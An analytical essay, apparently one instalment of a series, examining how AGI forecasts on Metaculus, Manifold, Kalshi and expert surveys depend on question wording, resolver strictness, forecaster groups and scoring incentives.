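The market that the series now follows has an unfinished definition. It starts from the "drop-in remote worker", an idea from the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. An AI would qualify if employers hiring for remote jobs generally preferred it to a person for its work and cost, leaving aside legal or public-relations reasons. The creator later suggested a Google DeepMind paper as the standard, but did not choose between its "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" levels. According to the page, people should not trade until the definition was ready, and the market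 would probably resolve the same way as other AGI markets on Manifold. Some of those markets now depend on this one.

The creator trades in this market too. He promised to explain his reasoning, listen to objections and let someone else make the final decision if necessary. One trader sold his shares anyway because he didn't think people should bet on markets that involve judgement calls. In reply, dreev argued that trust in a creator matters more than whether the creator has a stake, and that an honest creator with a position will tend to favour the other side. That is a fair defence of a market people join knowing who runs it, but traders who had bought shares in RemNi's series hadn't made that choice.

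The price for "before 2027" fell from 19% in April 2025 to 3% on 9 May 2026. If the chance of AGI had been the same every month, the approaching deadline alone would have reduced the price to about 8%. One trader attributed the drop to fading hype about new models. Another guessed people had realised that the moderators would decide the question and would be "predictably more conservative" than RemNi. Both explanations are plausible, and the price is consistent with either.

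The 3% also implies that traders considered a YES for the earlier market very unlikely, since AGI that arrived before 2026 would also have arrived before 2027. In February 2026, however, a trader had posted an article from *Nature* arguing that AI already had human-level intelligence and that the evidence was clear.

### The letter and the spirit

Suppose that a system passes every test in the weak question except *Montezuma's Revenge*. It passes an expert Turing test, scores very high on the SAT and solves the Winograd schemas, but after 100 hours of play it has explored only 23 of the game's 24 rooms.

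A strict resolver would leave the question open, because the text requires all 24 rooms. Hardly anyone would consider the missing room strong evidence about the system's general ability. If the developer then lost interest in the game, the question could stay open for years.

A resolver who followed the spirit of the question would accept the system. But if 23 rooms are enough, 20 might be too, so forecasters would have to predict the minimum a particular resolver would accept as well as how the technology will develop.

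The resolver's strictness can change the forecast date a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that everyone agrees the 23-room system will arrive in 2027 and another will explore all 24 rooms in 2030. They should forecast 2030 if the resolver is strict and 2027 if the resolver is lenient. If they don't know which they will get, the chance that the question resolves in 2027 is the chance that the resolver is lenient. Raising that chance from 45% to 55% would move the median from 2030 to 2027, without anyone changing their mind about AI. Real forecasts are spread over many years, so the median would move in the same direction but more gradually.

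a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail*, by an investor in blockchain companies, describes this problem in general terms. When people don't trust the way a market resolves, its price becomes a mixture of the chance of the event and traders' beliefs about the ruling. The article also shows how strict rules can fail. One contract on the end of the US government shutdown depended on a government website. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the site wasn't updated until the next day, so traders who had correctly predicted the 12th lost.

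*Types of specification problems in forecasting* calls a question "misaligned" if its text fails to capture what the person asking cares about, even if the text is clear. A substitute can still be useful if it provides enough information about what that person cares about. By that standard, failing to reach the 24th room is a poor reason to keep the weak question open, but a failed Turing test would be a good one, because an expert might have found something important that the system couldn't do. A resolver who wants to follow the spirit of the question therefore has to know what each test was meant to show.

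A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* thought that Metaculus questions fairly often resolve against the obvious answer because of a technicality, while the average Manifold market is far too vague. It is hard to write a question that avoids both problems. If Manifold required the same precision as Metaculus, many people wouldn't bother to write questions.

A reasonable compromise is to consult the author's intention only when the wording is unclear. This would help with the strong question's robot test, where "or the equivalent" could mean several things and the test's purpose suggests which objects should count. It wouldn't help with the 23-room system, because "all 24 rooms" is clear. Settling at a percentage wouldn't help much either, because although a yes-or-no market could pay 90% for a near miss, a question that asks for a date has to resolve to one.

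The a16z article proposes using language models as judges. The contract would specify a model and its exact instructions, and both would be recorded on a blockchain before trading began. Traders could then give the model a description of the 23-room system and check its ruling before betting. The model would hold no shares that could bias its ruling, and traders might be able to predict even its mistakes.

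Using an AI model as the judge would suit short contracts better than AGI questions, which can stay open for a decade. The model might have to assess a system far more capable than itself, possibly one made by the same company. It might also be unavailable by the time the question resolves, since companies retire old models. OpenAI retired GPT-4.5 within about a year of its most famous Turing test.

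## How far the forecast dates differ from question to question

In spring 2026, forecasters' dates for AGI ranged from mid-2028 to 2050, depending on the question. The table below lists the main dates from a twelve-week period. The two Metaculus dates come from the site's question list of 20 June, and the date for an announcement by any company comes from the Kalshi prices that PredictMarketCap listed on 28 March.

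The last row is from a survey in the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting nearer events) forecast the year in which most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, under a demanding definition.

| Question | Date of forecast (2026) | Median | Middle 50% | Forecasters |
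|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak question, Metaculus | 20 June | 23 June 2028 | November 2026 to March 2032 | about 1,700 |
| Any company announces AGI, Kalshi | 28 March | about August 2028 | ends after 2030 | – |
| OpenAI announces AGI, Kalshi | 3 April | after 2029, perhaps August 2030 | starts in late 2027 | – |
| Strong question, Metaculus | 20 June | February 2033 | March 2029 to June 2041 | about 1,900 |
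| Copy of the strong question, Manifold | April | 2036 (a mean) | – | 23 |
| *AGI When?*, Manifold | 9 May | 2046 (a mean) | – | about 1,100 |
| FRI panel | 20 April to 11 May | 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if before 2100 | 2039 to 2065 for experts | at least 264 |

The weak question and the any-company series have almost the same date, though their criteria have very little in common. The first requires a system to explore a maze in an Atari game, and the second requires a company to make a statement. A reader who saw both dates might wrongly think they confirmed each other.

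The Manifold figures look late partly because they are means. In Metaculus's June forecast for the strong question, a quarter of the probability lay after June 2041. If this last quarter averages 2060 (a guess) and each of the other three averages the middle of its range, the mean is about 2039, six years after the median. Manifold's copy of the strong question had a mean of 2036, so its traders may have been slightly more optimistic than Metaculus's forecasters about the same criteria, though there were only 23 traders.

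The date for *AGI When?* is harder to explain. The strong question includes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, so a system that met its criteria could very probably pass the test in *AGI When?* too. *AGI When?* should therefore have the earlier date, but its headline year on Manifold was 13 years later. The use of a mean explains some of the gap, and traders' doubts that anyone will hold the test probably explain much of the rest.

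The Manifold market's headline date was once much earlier, at 2031 in April 2025. One trader remarked in an undated comment that the old gap between Metaculus and Manifold had closed, since both now showed 2030, "with different definitions though".

### The weak–strong spread since 2022

The spread between the weak and strong questions is easier to follow over time, because both have been open on Metaculus since 2020. But the forecasts can be hard to date, because an archive can store a page long after the site produced it. For example, one archived copy of the strong question has a storage date in October 2025 and a median of 29 November 2031. It lists 1,421 forecasters, but the question already had 1,437 on 22 December 2024, so the forecast must be older than that. Pairing it with the weak question's forecast from October 2025 would give a spread of 4.1 years instead of 5.7.

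The oldest pair in the next table comes from Rose Hadshar, who compared Metaculus's dates with the results of a forecasting tournament in 2022. Where Metaculus gives only a month, the spread is measured to the middle of that month.

| Date of forecast | Weak question | Strong question | Spread | Evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | about 12 years | Hadshar gives the day, but only the year of each median |
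| Before 21 December 2024 | 21 October 2027 | 31 July 2032 | 4.8 years | The Metaculus copy is from February 2025, but lists fewer forecasters than on 21 December |
| 21–22 December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | 1 January 2032 | 5.1 years | Storage dates of the weak and strong questions' pages |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | 5.7 years | Storage date, and news stories from 29 October on the Metaculus page |
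| 20 March 2026 | 11 April 2028 | August 2032 | 4.3 years | The day on which Longterm Wiki copied the list |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | 4.6 years | Storage date |
| By 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | 3.2 years | Storage date, and more comments than in June |

The newest pair of forecasts may be somewhat older than 26 October. They are later than 20 June, because the number of comments on Metaculus rose between the June copy and the October copy, from 617 to 682 for the weak question and from 654 to 670 for the strong one. Their exact date is unknown. If they date from before 23 September, that would explain why the weak question's lower quartile appears to be in the past.

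Both dates were moving quickly well before 2024. One team in the 2022 tournament noted that the weak question's median had moved six years closer that year. By mid-2023, the median was January 2026, about 25 years earlier than it had been in early 2020, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

The table may also make the changes since then look smoother than they were. On 22 February 2025, the strong question's median on Metaculus was 4 April 2030, 21 months earlier than it had been two months before. By October it had moved more than three years later. If the weak question's median was still December 2026 in February, the spread was about 3.3 years, almost the same as in the newest copy, so the latest narrowing could be another temporary swing.

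### What could have narrowed the spread

From October 2025 to October 2026, the gap between the strong and weak questions narrowed overall, almost entirely because the strong question's median moved about 31 months earlier. The weak question's median moved by only six weeks.

Forecasters may now expect capable robots sooner. A forecaster who thinks the robot test will be the last of the strong question's criteria to be met can give an earlier date only if they expect a robot to pass that test sooner. They might expect this without having seen a robot do anything new, because they think AI systems will soon speed up research on robots.

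But the spread would also shrink if forecasters expected everything in AI to happen faster. In June, the weak question's median was 2.0 years away and the strong question's was 6.7 years away. If forecasters had cut both waits by 40%, the waits would have fallen to 1.2 and 4.0 years, and the spread to 2.8 years. The actual spread fell only to 3.2 years. So although the strong question's date moved further, its wait didn't shrink by a larger proportion, and the dates give no clear sign that forecasters became especially optimistic about robots.

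The median date for the weak question was about two years away in December 2024, October 2025, March 2026 and June 2026. It moved later by nearly as much time as had passed, even though AI improved a great deal over those 18 months.

A constant wait makes sense if forecasters are waiting for someone to test AI rather than for AI to improve. If a capable system already exists, and each year there is a 29% chance that somebody puts it through all the tests and publishes the result, the median wait is two years. It will still be two years next year if nobody has done this by then. This fits the idea that the old video game and the defunct chatbot contest were delaying the weak question's resolution more than any lack of ability was. But repeated over-optimism would produce the same pattern.

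The spread narrowed by about 16 months between October 2025 and March 2026, and this delay in the weak question's date accounts for six of them. The delay can't explain the change after June, when both dates moved earlier and the wait until the weak question's date fell to roughly a year.

The median may also have moved because the group of forecasters changed, but new forecasters alone can't have moved it much. In June, the strong question's combined forecast gave a 25% chance of resolution by March 2029 and a 50% chance by February 2033, which implies roughly 35% by November 2030. That 35% had to rise to 50% for November 2030 to become the median. The number of forecasters stayed at about 1,900, so at most 100 or so can have joined. Even if all of them were certain that the question would resolve by November 2030, and every forecast counted equally, the combined probability would have risen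 only to about 39%.

However, Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so a few hundred regulars who update often could move the median a long way while everyone else's forecasts stayed the same. The most likely explanation for the latest change is that active forecasters shortened their estimates for AI in general, which took more years off the question with the later date.

### More than a difference in wording

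The strong question doesn't include the weak question's Atari game, Winograd schemas or SAT. A system could build the model car and pass the two-hour Turing test without ever having played *Montezuma's Revenge*, and the strong question would then resolve while the weak one stayed open. So the spread between their dates isn't the extra time that a harder wording adds.

The two questions also don't have all the same forecasters. In the newest copy, about 1,800 people had forecast on the weak question and about 1,900 on the strong one. Most may have answered both, but some clearly hadn't, and those who did may have last updated their two forecasts at very different times.

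Even if exactly the same people had answered both questions on the same day, the difference between the medians wouldn't have to match the gap that a typical forecaster expects. For example, take three invented forecasters:

| Forecaster | Weak question | Strong question | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 2027 | 2036 | 9 years |
| Eli | 2028 | 2030 | 2 years |
| Farah | 2031 | 2032 | 1 year |
| **Median** | **2028** | **2032** | **2 years** |

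The medians are four years apart, although the median gap is two years and nobody expects four.

The gap between the two questions' dates also depends on which part of the forecast you compare. In the newest copy, the lower quartiles are 1.5 years apart, but the upper quartiles are seven years apart. Forecasters who expect slow progress seem to think the choice of question matters much more than those who expect fast progress do.

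### All tasks or all occupations

Researchers can separate the effect of wording from the effect of who answers by randomly assigning different wordings within one group of people. AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has done this with AI researchers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results of its 2022 and 2023 surveys in a journal in October 2025, under the title *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

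In the 2023 survey, 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues gave their predictions. A random 1,714 of them answered a question about when machines will be able to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and 774 others answered one about when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups were asked to consider what was feasible rather than what people would adopt, and to ignore cases such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself.

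In all three surveys that included both questions, the forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation was much later than the date for every task. The occupation date should be about the same or earlier, since occupations consist of tasks and machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation.

| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Difference |
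|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

To get these dates, the researchers fitted a curve to the three pairs of a year and a probability that each person gave, averaged everyone's curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. The dates are therefore not the answers of a typical respondent.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the difference. They note that only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people in the occupation group had also just predicted when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable.

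The occupations exercise seems the better explanation. People who have just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably use it to date the automation of all jobs, which is the right approach when one criterion determines when the whole question resolves. People who read "every task" without doing the exercise first may think of ordinary tasks and forget the difficult ones. If so, the later date came from the more careful reading of the question.

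The careers organisation 80,000 Hours suggests in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that respondents may have imagined people still working in a few jobs, such as the priesthood, even after machines were better at every task. That is plausible, but respondents who did this ignored the instruction to leave out any advantage that comes from being human.

The 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats the difference as a framing effect, meaning that people answered differently because of how the question was worded. But it misdescribes the task question as being about machines that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". A long gap would be reasonable with that wording, because most professions are easier to automate than all of them. The gap is strange because the actual wording covered every task.

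Different wordings can produce a proportional gap as large as the one between Metaculus's questions, even when the events hardly differ. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers put the automation of all occupations 93 years away, nearly four times as far as the automation of all tasks, which they put 24 years away. In June 2026, the median for Metaculus's strong question was a little over three times as far away as the median for its weak question. The survey result may apply less to Metaculus, because the researchers were not practised forecasters and Metaculus's users can read the criteria as often as they like.

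Forecast dates also depend on the format of the answer. Half of the respondents gave a year for each of several fixed probabilities, and the other half gave a probability for each of several fixed years. On the same task question, the 50% point was 17 years away among people who gave years and 34 years away among those who gave probabilities. A series of Kalshi contracts with different deadlines resembles the fixed-years format, while Metaculus users enter a full probability distribution over dates. Part of the difference between two platforms could therefore come from how they collect forecasts.

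### Almost the same question, different forecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is the best test of how much forecasts depend on who makes them. FRI ran it for four months with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who worked in teams. They had incentives to predict accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

One question was about when a unified AI system would first meet four conditions. Three were close to the strong question's Turing test, question-answering test and programming test. The fourth was learning *Montezuma's Revenge*, as in the weak question, instead of passing the robot test. 80,000 Hours lists the tournament as using the same definition as Metaculus, which is wrong about the fourth condition.

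Hadshar gives the medians for 31 October 2022, the day on which participants stopped updating. Metaculus's dates are from the same day.

| Forecasters | Question | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | Weak question | 2028 |
| Metaculus users | Strong question | 2040 |
| 23–24 experts | Tournament question | 2046 |
| 32–34 superforecasters | Tournament question | 2060 |

If Metaculus's users had answered the tournament's question, their date would presumably have fallen between 2028 and 2040. The tournament's Turing test is harder than the weak question's, and most people would probably have considered playing an Atari game easier than building a model car. On that assumption, the superforecasters' date was at least 20 years later than Metaculus's users would have given, and the experts' at least six years later. The choice of question changed the date by 12 years on Metaculus that day,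 so the choice of forecasters mattered at least as much.

There are reasons to distrust both groups. 80,000 Hours points out that Metaculus's forecasters seem unusually interested in AI, and that the superforecasters knew little about it and had already misjudged how fast developers would increase the computing power used in training. The tournament also ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which led many people to shorten their estimates.

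Forecasters with strong records also give different dates. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a group of highly successful forecasters with a particular interest in AI, gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 63% chance by 2050. A straight line between the two crosses 50% in about 2042, which is 18 years before the superforecasters' date. Samotsvety's criteria weren't obviously easier to meet, since the machine had to pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human who could consult experts. ChatGPT had come out by then, which may explain some of the difference.

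The superforecasters' own answers in the tournament also varied with the question. Asked whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligent machines, would affirm that AGI exists, the median superforecaster gave a 20.5% chance by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. This puts the 50% point in about 2077, 17 years later than their date for a system that passes the four tests.

In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour, or a comparably profound transformation of the economy. The superforecasters could consistently expect a system to pass four tests by 2060 and doubt that AI will replace all workers by 2070. But quoting one forecast as their view on AGI would give a very different impression from quoting the other.

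Metaculus and Manifold users have also disagreed about the test in the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor. In autumn 2025, the two sites' forecasts were 33 points apart. The criteria were the same, so the gap must come from the forecasters themselves, how each site combines their forecasts, or different expectations about how the question would be resolved.

### The panel question of 2026

FRI's 2026 question has the most demanding definition of AGI in the first table. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

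The experts' median of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree by 2100 that AGI exists, which they gave an 80% chance. For an overall chance of 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 50/80, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the median and the upper quartile, so the unconditional median is roughly halfway between 2050 and 2065, in about 2057 or 2058. Metaculus's median for the strong question has no such condition, so the fair comparison in spring 2026 was between its February 2033 and the experts' late 2050s.

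The question is also about the panel's opinion. A respondent who expects a qualifying system in 2040 might think most colleagues would take another five years to accept it, and so answer 2045. This is easy to overlook. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report on an earlier survey because it had presented predictions of what the panel would say as plain probabilities. Commenters discuss this error under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

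The definition and the choice of people both contribute to the late date. Scott Alexander uses a similar but less strict definition, AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it an even chance by 2034. It would be surprising if the last 10% of jobs alone accounted for the 16-year difference.

The superforecasters' median on the 2026 panel was 2047, three years earlier than the experts', whereas in the 2022 tournament it had been 14 years later than the experts'. The panel also forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Although that question leaves far less room for interpretation than one about AGI, the three groups' medians still spanned nine years.

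## Whether forecasters price the wording or the capability

The weak question's date is about three years earlier than the strong one's, but this doesn't prove that forecasters read the criteria. Someone who saw only the word "weakly" in the title, and didn't know that the question involves an Atari game, would also choose an earlier date.

There are two main hypotheses about what forecasters do. On the wording hypothesis, they estimate when a system will meet the written criteria, including any delay before somebody runs the tests. On the general-idea hypothesis, they have their own notion of AGI, estimate when it will arrive, and pay little attention to the fine print. The hypotheses differ in what they predict:

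| What happens | Wording hypothesis | General-idea hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| The binding criterion becomes easier | The date moves earlier | No change |
| The title changes but the tests don't | No change | The date moves |
| AI improves in ways that have little to do with the tests | Little change | The date moves earlier |
| AI improves but nobody runs the tests | The date keeps moving later | The date moves earlier |

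A forecaster can also do a bit of both, for example by starting from a general view of AI progress and adding a few years for the robot.

### Superintelligence before the model car

A third Metaculus question, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021), covers the time from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI, so it can be used to check the other two against each other. In the copy from 26 October 2026, its median is 28.1 months. Adding that to the weak question's median of 3 September 2027 gives early January 2030, ten months before the strong question's median of 8 November 2030. In October 2025, the same calculation gave July 2030, nearly three years before the strong question's median at the time.

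So forecasters seem to expect superintelligence before a system that can chat for two hours and build a model Ferrari. That would be very strange, because a superintelligence could presumably hold a conversation, and software is the main limit on robots.

The sum is misleading, though, because adding medians tends to give too early a date, as it does with the delay before somebody runs a test. Long tails make the error much larger. If two independent waits are each equally likely to last 1, 2 or 12 years, each has a median of 2 years, and the medians add up to 4. But five of the nine equally likely combinations include at least one 12-year wait, so the median total is 13 years.

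Metaculus's forecasts have long tails like these. The quartiles for the interval are 8.45 and 117 months, so forecasters give a 25% chance that it lasts almost ten years or more. The next table shows the sum of the two waits if they are perfectly correlated and if they are independent. With perfect correlation, a late weak AGI always comes with a correspondingly long interval, so the medians can be added. The dates for independent waits are rough estimates from skewed (log-normal) curves fitted to the published quartiles.

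| Date of forecast | Superintelligence, if the waits are perfectly correlated | Superintelligence, if they are independent | Strong question's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| About November 2024 | April 2031 | mid-2034 | July 2032 |
| Late October 2025 | July 2030 | mid-2033 | June 2033 |
| By 26 October 2026 | January 2030 | early 2032 | November 2030 |

The strong median falls between the two estimates in the first and last rows, and close to the later one in the second. The true correlation is probably positive, since slow progress in AI would lengthen both waits, but it needn't be perfect. It could even be negative. For example, if the weak question stays open for years because nobody holds a Turing test, less time will remain until superintelligence when it resolves. The medians therefore don't prove that the forecasts contradict each other.

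The faster forecasts are still somewhat inconsistent. If the weak question's date and the interval are perfectly correlated, their lower quartiles add up to June 2027, nine months before the strong question's lower quartile of March 2028. The upper quartiles add up to August 2039, almost three years after the strong question's, so slower forecasts don't have the same problem.

The rest may be because different people answered the two questions. Only 357 people had answered the interval question, compared with about 1,900 for the strong one, and people who choose to forecast superintelligence are probably more likely to expect it soon. A related question, about the wait from weak AGI to a superintelligent "oracle" that only answers questions, shows how much this can matter. A full superintelligence could presumably answer questions too, so the oracle shouldn't come later. But in October 2025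 the upper quartile was 159 months for the oracle, from casens's page, and 135 months for superintelligence, according to Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020). The oracle question had 240 forecasters and the superintelligence question had 332.

Even a real contradiction would be poor evidence that forecasters ignore the criteria. Someone with only a general idea of AGI would go by the names and expect weak AGI first, then AGI, then superintelligence. The criteria give a reason to reverse the last two, because a superintelligence could exist for a while before anybody had it build the car and take a Turing test.

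The interval's history also slightly supports the wording hypothesis. On casens's page, its median was 42.2 months in November 2024, when 283 people had answered. It then fell by 14 months, while the weak question's date moved only seven weeks earlier, from 21 October to 3 September 2027. Forecasters going by a general idea of AI progress would probably have moved both events closer, while those who thought the weak question's date depended mostly on when someone ran its tests might have moved only superintelligence closer.

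### When the text changes and AI doesn't

According to Metaculus, the strong question's scale ran to 24 December 2199 in August 2025, with 1.4% of the probability after that date. By 26 February 2026 the scale ended in 2079, as Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* shows. Metaculus may have shortened it to give forecasters finer control over the next few decades, but the copies don't include a reason.

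Neither hypothesis predicts that this would move the median, since a forecaster who expected AGI in 2120 could still place that probability beyond the end of the scale. The median hardly moved, from June 2033 at the end of October 2025 to April 2033 in late February. The tail may have changed more. The upper quartile moved from June 2045 in October to June 2041 the following June, perhaps because people drew their curves differently on a shorter scale or because they expected faster progress.

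Changes to the tests should be more revealing. In February 2025, *Forecasting AGI* still listed the requirement of at least 75% in every task of the MMLU exam, and the strong median was mid-2030. A year later, the requirement was gone and the median had moved almost three years further out. An easier exam can't be a reason to expect a later date, so something else must have moved the median. This doesn't show that forecasters missed the change, because an easier exam shouldn't have affected their date if they expected the robot test to be met last.

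Ordinary movements in the median can also hide the effect of a change in wording. On 15 March 2026 the strong median was September 2032, seven months earlier than in the copy from 26 February, according to Longterm Wiki. Both copies had the same visible criteria and 650 comments. If forecasters were reacting to the wording, they must have interpreted the same text in a new way, and nobody had posted a new interpretation.

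A larger movement came in late 2024, when the weak median went from 2 October 2027 in mid-November to 11 December 2026 on 21 December, nearly ten months earlier in about five weeks. During those weeks OpenAI released its full o1 model and announced o3, whose best-known results were in mathematics, programming and abstract puzzles, not Winograd schemas or *Montezuma's Revenge*. Metaculus listed 1,554 forecasters on the question by then, only about 30 more than in the last copy of the page from before the move, so newcomers can't explain much of the change.

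This is some of the best evidence for the general-idea hypothesis, but a careful reader could have reacted the same way. Better general models make it more likely that one will soon pass the Turing test and play the game, even if nobody has tried. The date then drifted back to October 2027 within a year although models kept improving, which seems less careful.

The limit on SAT exams in the training data is a better test, since so few models could meet it. The March 2023 copy of the weak question in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) still included the limit, yet by the middle of 2023 the median was January 2026. Forecasters who took the limit literally should have been far more pessimistic and put a lot of probability on the question never resolving. In December 2024, forecasters put only 1% of the probability on dates after the start of 2200.

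The forecasters may not have read the limit, or they may have read it and assumed that Metaculus's administrators wouldn't enforce it. Those who assumed this were probably right, since Metaculus seems to have dropped the limit later. Predicting a lenient ruling instead of the literal result is a third possibility besides the two hypotheses. A forecaster who does this may know the text well, but their date will look just like that of someone who didn't read it.

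The weak question's change of title is another natural experiment. If the median had suddenly moved earlier when "weakly" was added, that would have favoured the general-idea hypothesis. The median did move earlier in 2022, but impressive new language models also came out that year, and the exact date of the title change is unclear.

### Forecasts for dates that have passed

In the October 2026 copy, forecasters put a quarter of the weak question's probability on dates before 23 September, more than a month before the copy was made. If the question was still open, these forecasters might seem to have stopped paying attention.

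The simplest explanation is that the page was older than its storage date. If it was at least 33 days older, the lower quartile was still in the future at the time. Other archived copies have been out of date by much more than that.

Stale forecasts are another possibility. Metaculus lets users withdraw a forecast they no longer want to update, but they have to remember to do it. If most people had left old forecasts in place, the lower quartile date would have passed long ago. In December 2024, it was 10 September 2025. It had moved to 9 January 2026 in a copy Metaculus stored at the end of August 2025, and to 9 April 2026 two months after that. Enough people were updating to keep it at least four months in the future each time.

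Probability on past dates can also be perfectly sensible, because the weak question's early wording backdates the answer to the first public description of the system. Someone who thinks that GPT-6 Astra will eventually qualify might therefore forecast 3 September 2026, the day of its launch. (A stricter reader could argue that its capabilities count as described only when somebody reports results on the four tests.)

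Metaculus's question about the MMLU exam has the same pattern, even though nobody is likely to confuse a multiple-choice exam with AGI. A copy stored on 26 August 2025 shows a median of 18 August 2025 and a lower quartile of 29 October 2024. About half the probability was therefore on dates that had already passed, and several models had scores that arguably met the threshold. By November, with only six more forecasters, the median had moved to January 2026. Past dates in a forecast are therefore weak evidence that forecasters are ignoring the criteria, since they could equally come from forecasters who know the criteria well and expect a late ruling.

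### What forecasters say they are doing

In online discussions of the Metaculus dates, several commenters have doubted that forecasters use the written criteria. One argued that a median of 2027 for the weak question was unreasonable, because any judge could identify a commercial chatbot by asking for help with chemical weapons and getting a lecture. Others thought that regular Metaculus users were used to noticing where a question's text differs from its title. None of them had data on how many people had read the criteria.

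The clearest mistakes in these discussions come from people quoting the forecasts. One writer presented a median date as the year in which AI would outperform people at every relevant task, and conceded the point when a reader noted that the criteria included no such requirement. This shows how easily a date gets quoted without its criteria, but the forecasters themselves may have read the criteria.

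Metaculus also asks users to list and vote on "key factors" that could affect a forecast. On the weak question in October 2025, the top ones were:

- a war over Taiwan
- AI agents that could reliably carry out more than 50 steps
- an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna
- delays to power connections, and export controls on chips
- long-term contracts for computing power.

The eight factors displayed on the strong question in early 2026 included the same concerns about Taiwan, agents and power, along with funding and government policy. None referred to a robot, a Turing test or any of the benchmarks.

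This fits the general-idea hypothesis, since people seem to be discussing the pace of AI as a whole. But the lists are weak evidence. The Vienna item is presumably a joke, and the strong question's page labels a loss of funding for AI companies as something that would make AGI come earlier. The most popular factor had 84 votes, while the question had about 1,800 forecasters. War or a shortage of electricity would also delay a robot that can build a Ferrari, along with everything else in AI.

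Manifold's traders leave more evidence of close reading. On *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the trader who cited *Montezuma's Revenge* and the unified-system clause spent 500 mana on NO. Another claimed that a system had met every requirement except the Turing test and that clause, and someone quickly corrected them about *Montezuma's Revenge*. A third asked the creator in several ways whether the market could resolve YES if nobody had held the Turing test.

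The Manifold market's price, 29% in March 2025, is harder to interpret. A straight line between the lower quartile and the median in Metaculus's December 2024 copy implies about a 31% chance that the weak question would resolve by the end of 2025. The two figures are close, even though the Manifold market depended on the opinion of industry experts and Metaculus's question on the four tests. Traders may have borrowed Metaculus's forecast without adjusting for the different rule. Or they may have thought that experts would be about as hard to satisfy as the tests, in which case the match is a coincidence.

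Traders in the Manifold market on whether the strong question is too weak gave a 76% chance that the question would resolve on a system that it would be absurd to call AGI. Anyone who believes this and forecasts the written criteria should give the strong question an earlier date than AGI. The market had only seven traders, so it shows that some people distinguish the criteria from AGI, but not how many do.

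### What forecasters gain by reading the rules

Reading a question takes a few minutes, but working out what each test requires takes much longer. The reward on Metaculus is small, and it comes as a score when the question resolves, which might be in 2030 or long after. *Numerical question updates*, an early Metaculus post about scoring, noted that date questions gave no points before they resolved. Every outcome past the end of the scale also earned the same points, so forecasters had no reason to distinguish a very late date from "never".

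Forecasters also get little reward for updating. Metaculus's main scores average over the time that a question is open. If the strong question resolves on its median date, it will have been open for more than ten years, so a better forecast for one month would affect less than 1% of that average. Metaculus also has a "spot" score, which depends on the forecast at one moment. For the strong question that moment was 25 August 2020, two days after it opened and before either of its benchmarks existed, so later updates can't change that score.

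People who forecast for interest or reputation may still read the resolution criteria closely, and the proper scoring rule gives them no reason to misstate what they believe. But a forecaster with a general view of AI and only a minute to spare can express that view most quickly by changing their predicted date on a question with "general AI" in its title.

Manifold's long questions have a similar problem. If a trader thinks there is a 90% chance that the strong question is too weak, and the price is 76%, buying YES would bring an average gain of about 18%. If the market resolved in November 2030, that would be around 4% a year, in mana that the trader can't cash out. Manifold's copy of the strong question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, shows how little a forecast can move when few people trade on it. Its expected year was 2036.04 in April 2025 and 2036.38 in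 April 2026, with 23 traders both times. Metaculus's date for the same criteria moved by more than two years between February 2025 and March 2026.

Short-term real-money contracts reward close reading of the resolution criteria much sooner. If a headline persuades people to buy shares because of a remark that can't count toward resolution, someone who knows the rule can sell to them and collect within months. The reward is limited, though, because the AGI contracts are so small.

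### Which hypothesis fits which platform

The evidence from Kalshi and Polymarket best fits the hypothesis that traders price the wording. The contracts are about announcements, so traders can hardly miss that they are betting on what a company says. Prices for an announcement by OpenAI have stayed well below prices for an announcement by any company, as the rules imply. The reported jump after Jensen Huang's remark suggests that some buyers react to the word "AGI" in a headline, but the jump didn't last. The conclusion is fairly firm for traders who stay in the market but weaker for the price on any given day, because one careless buyer can move it.

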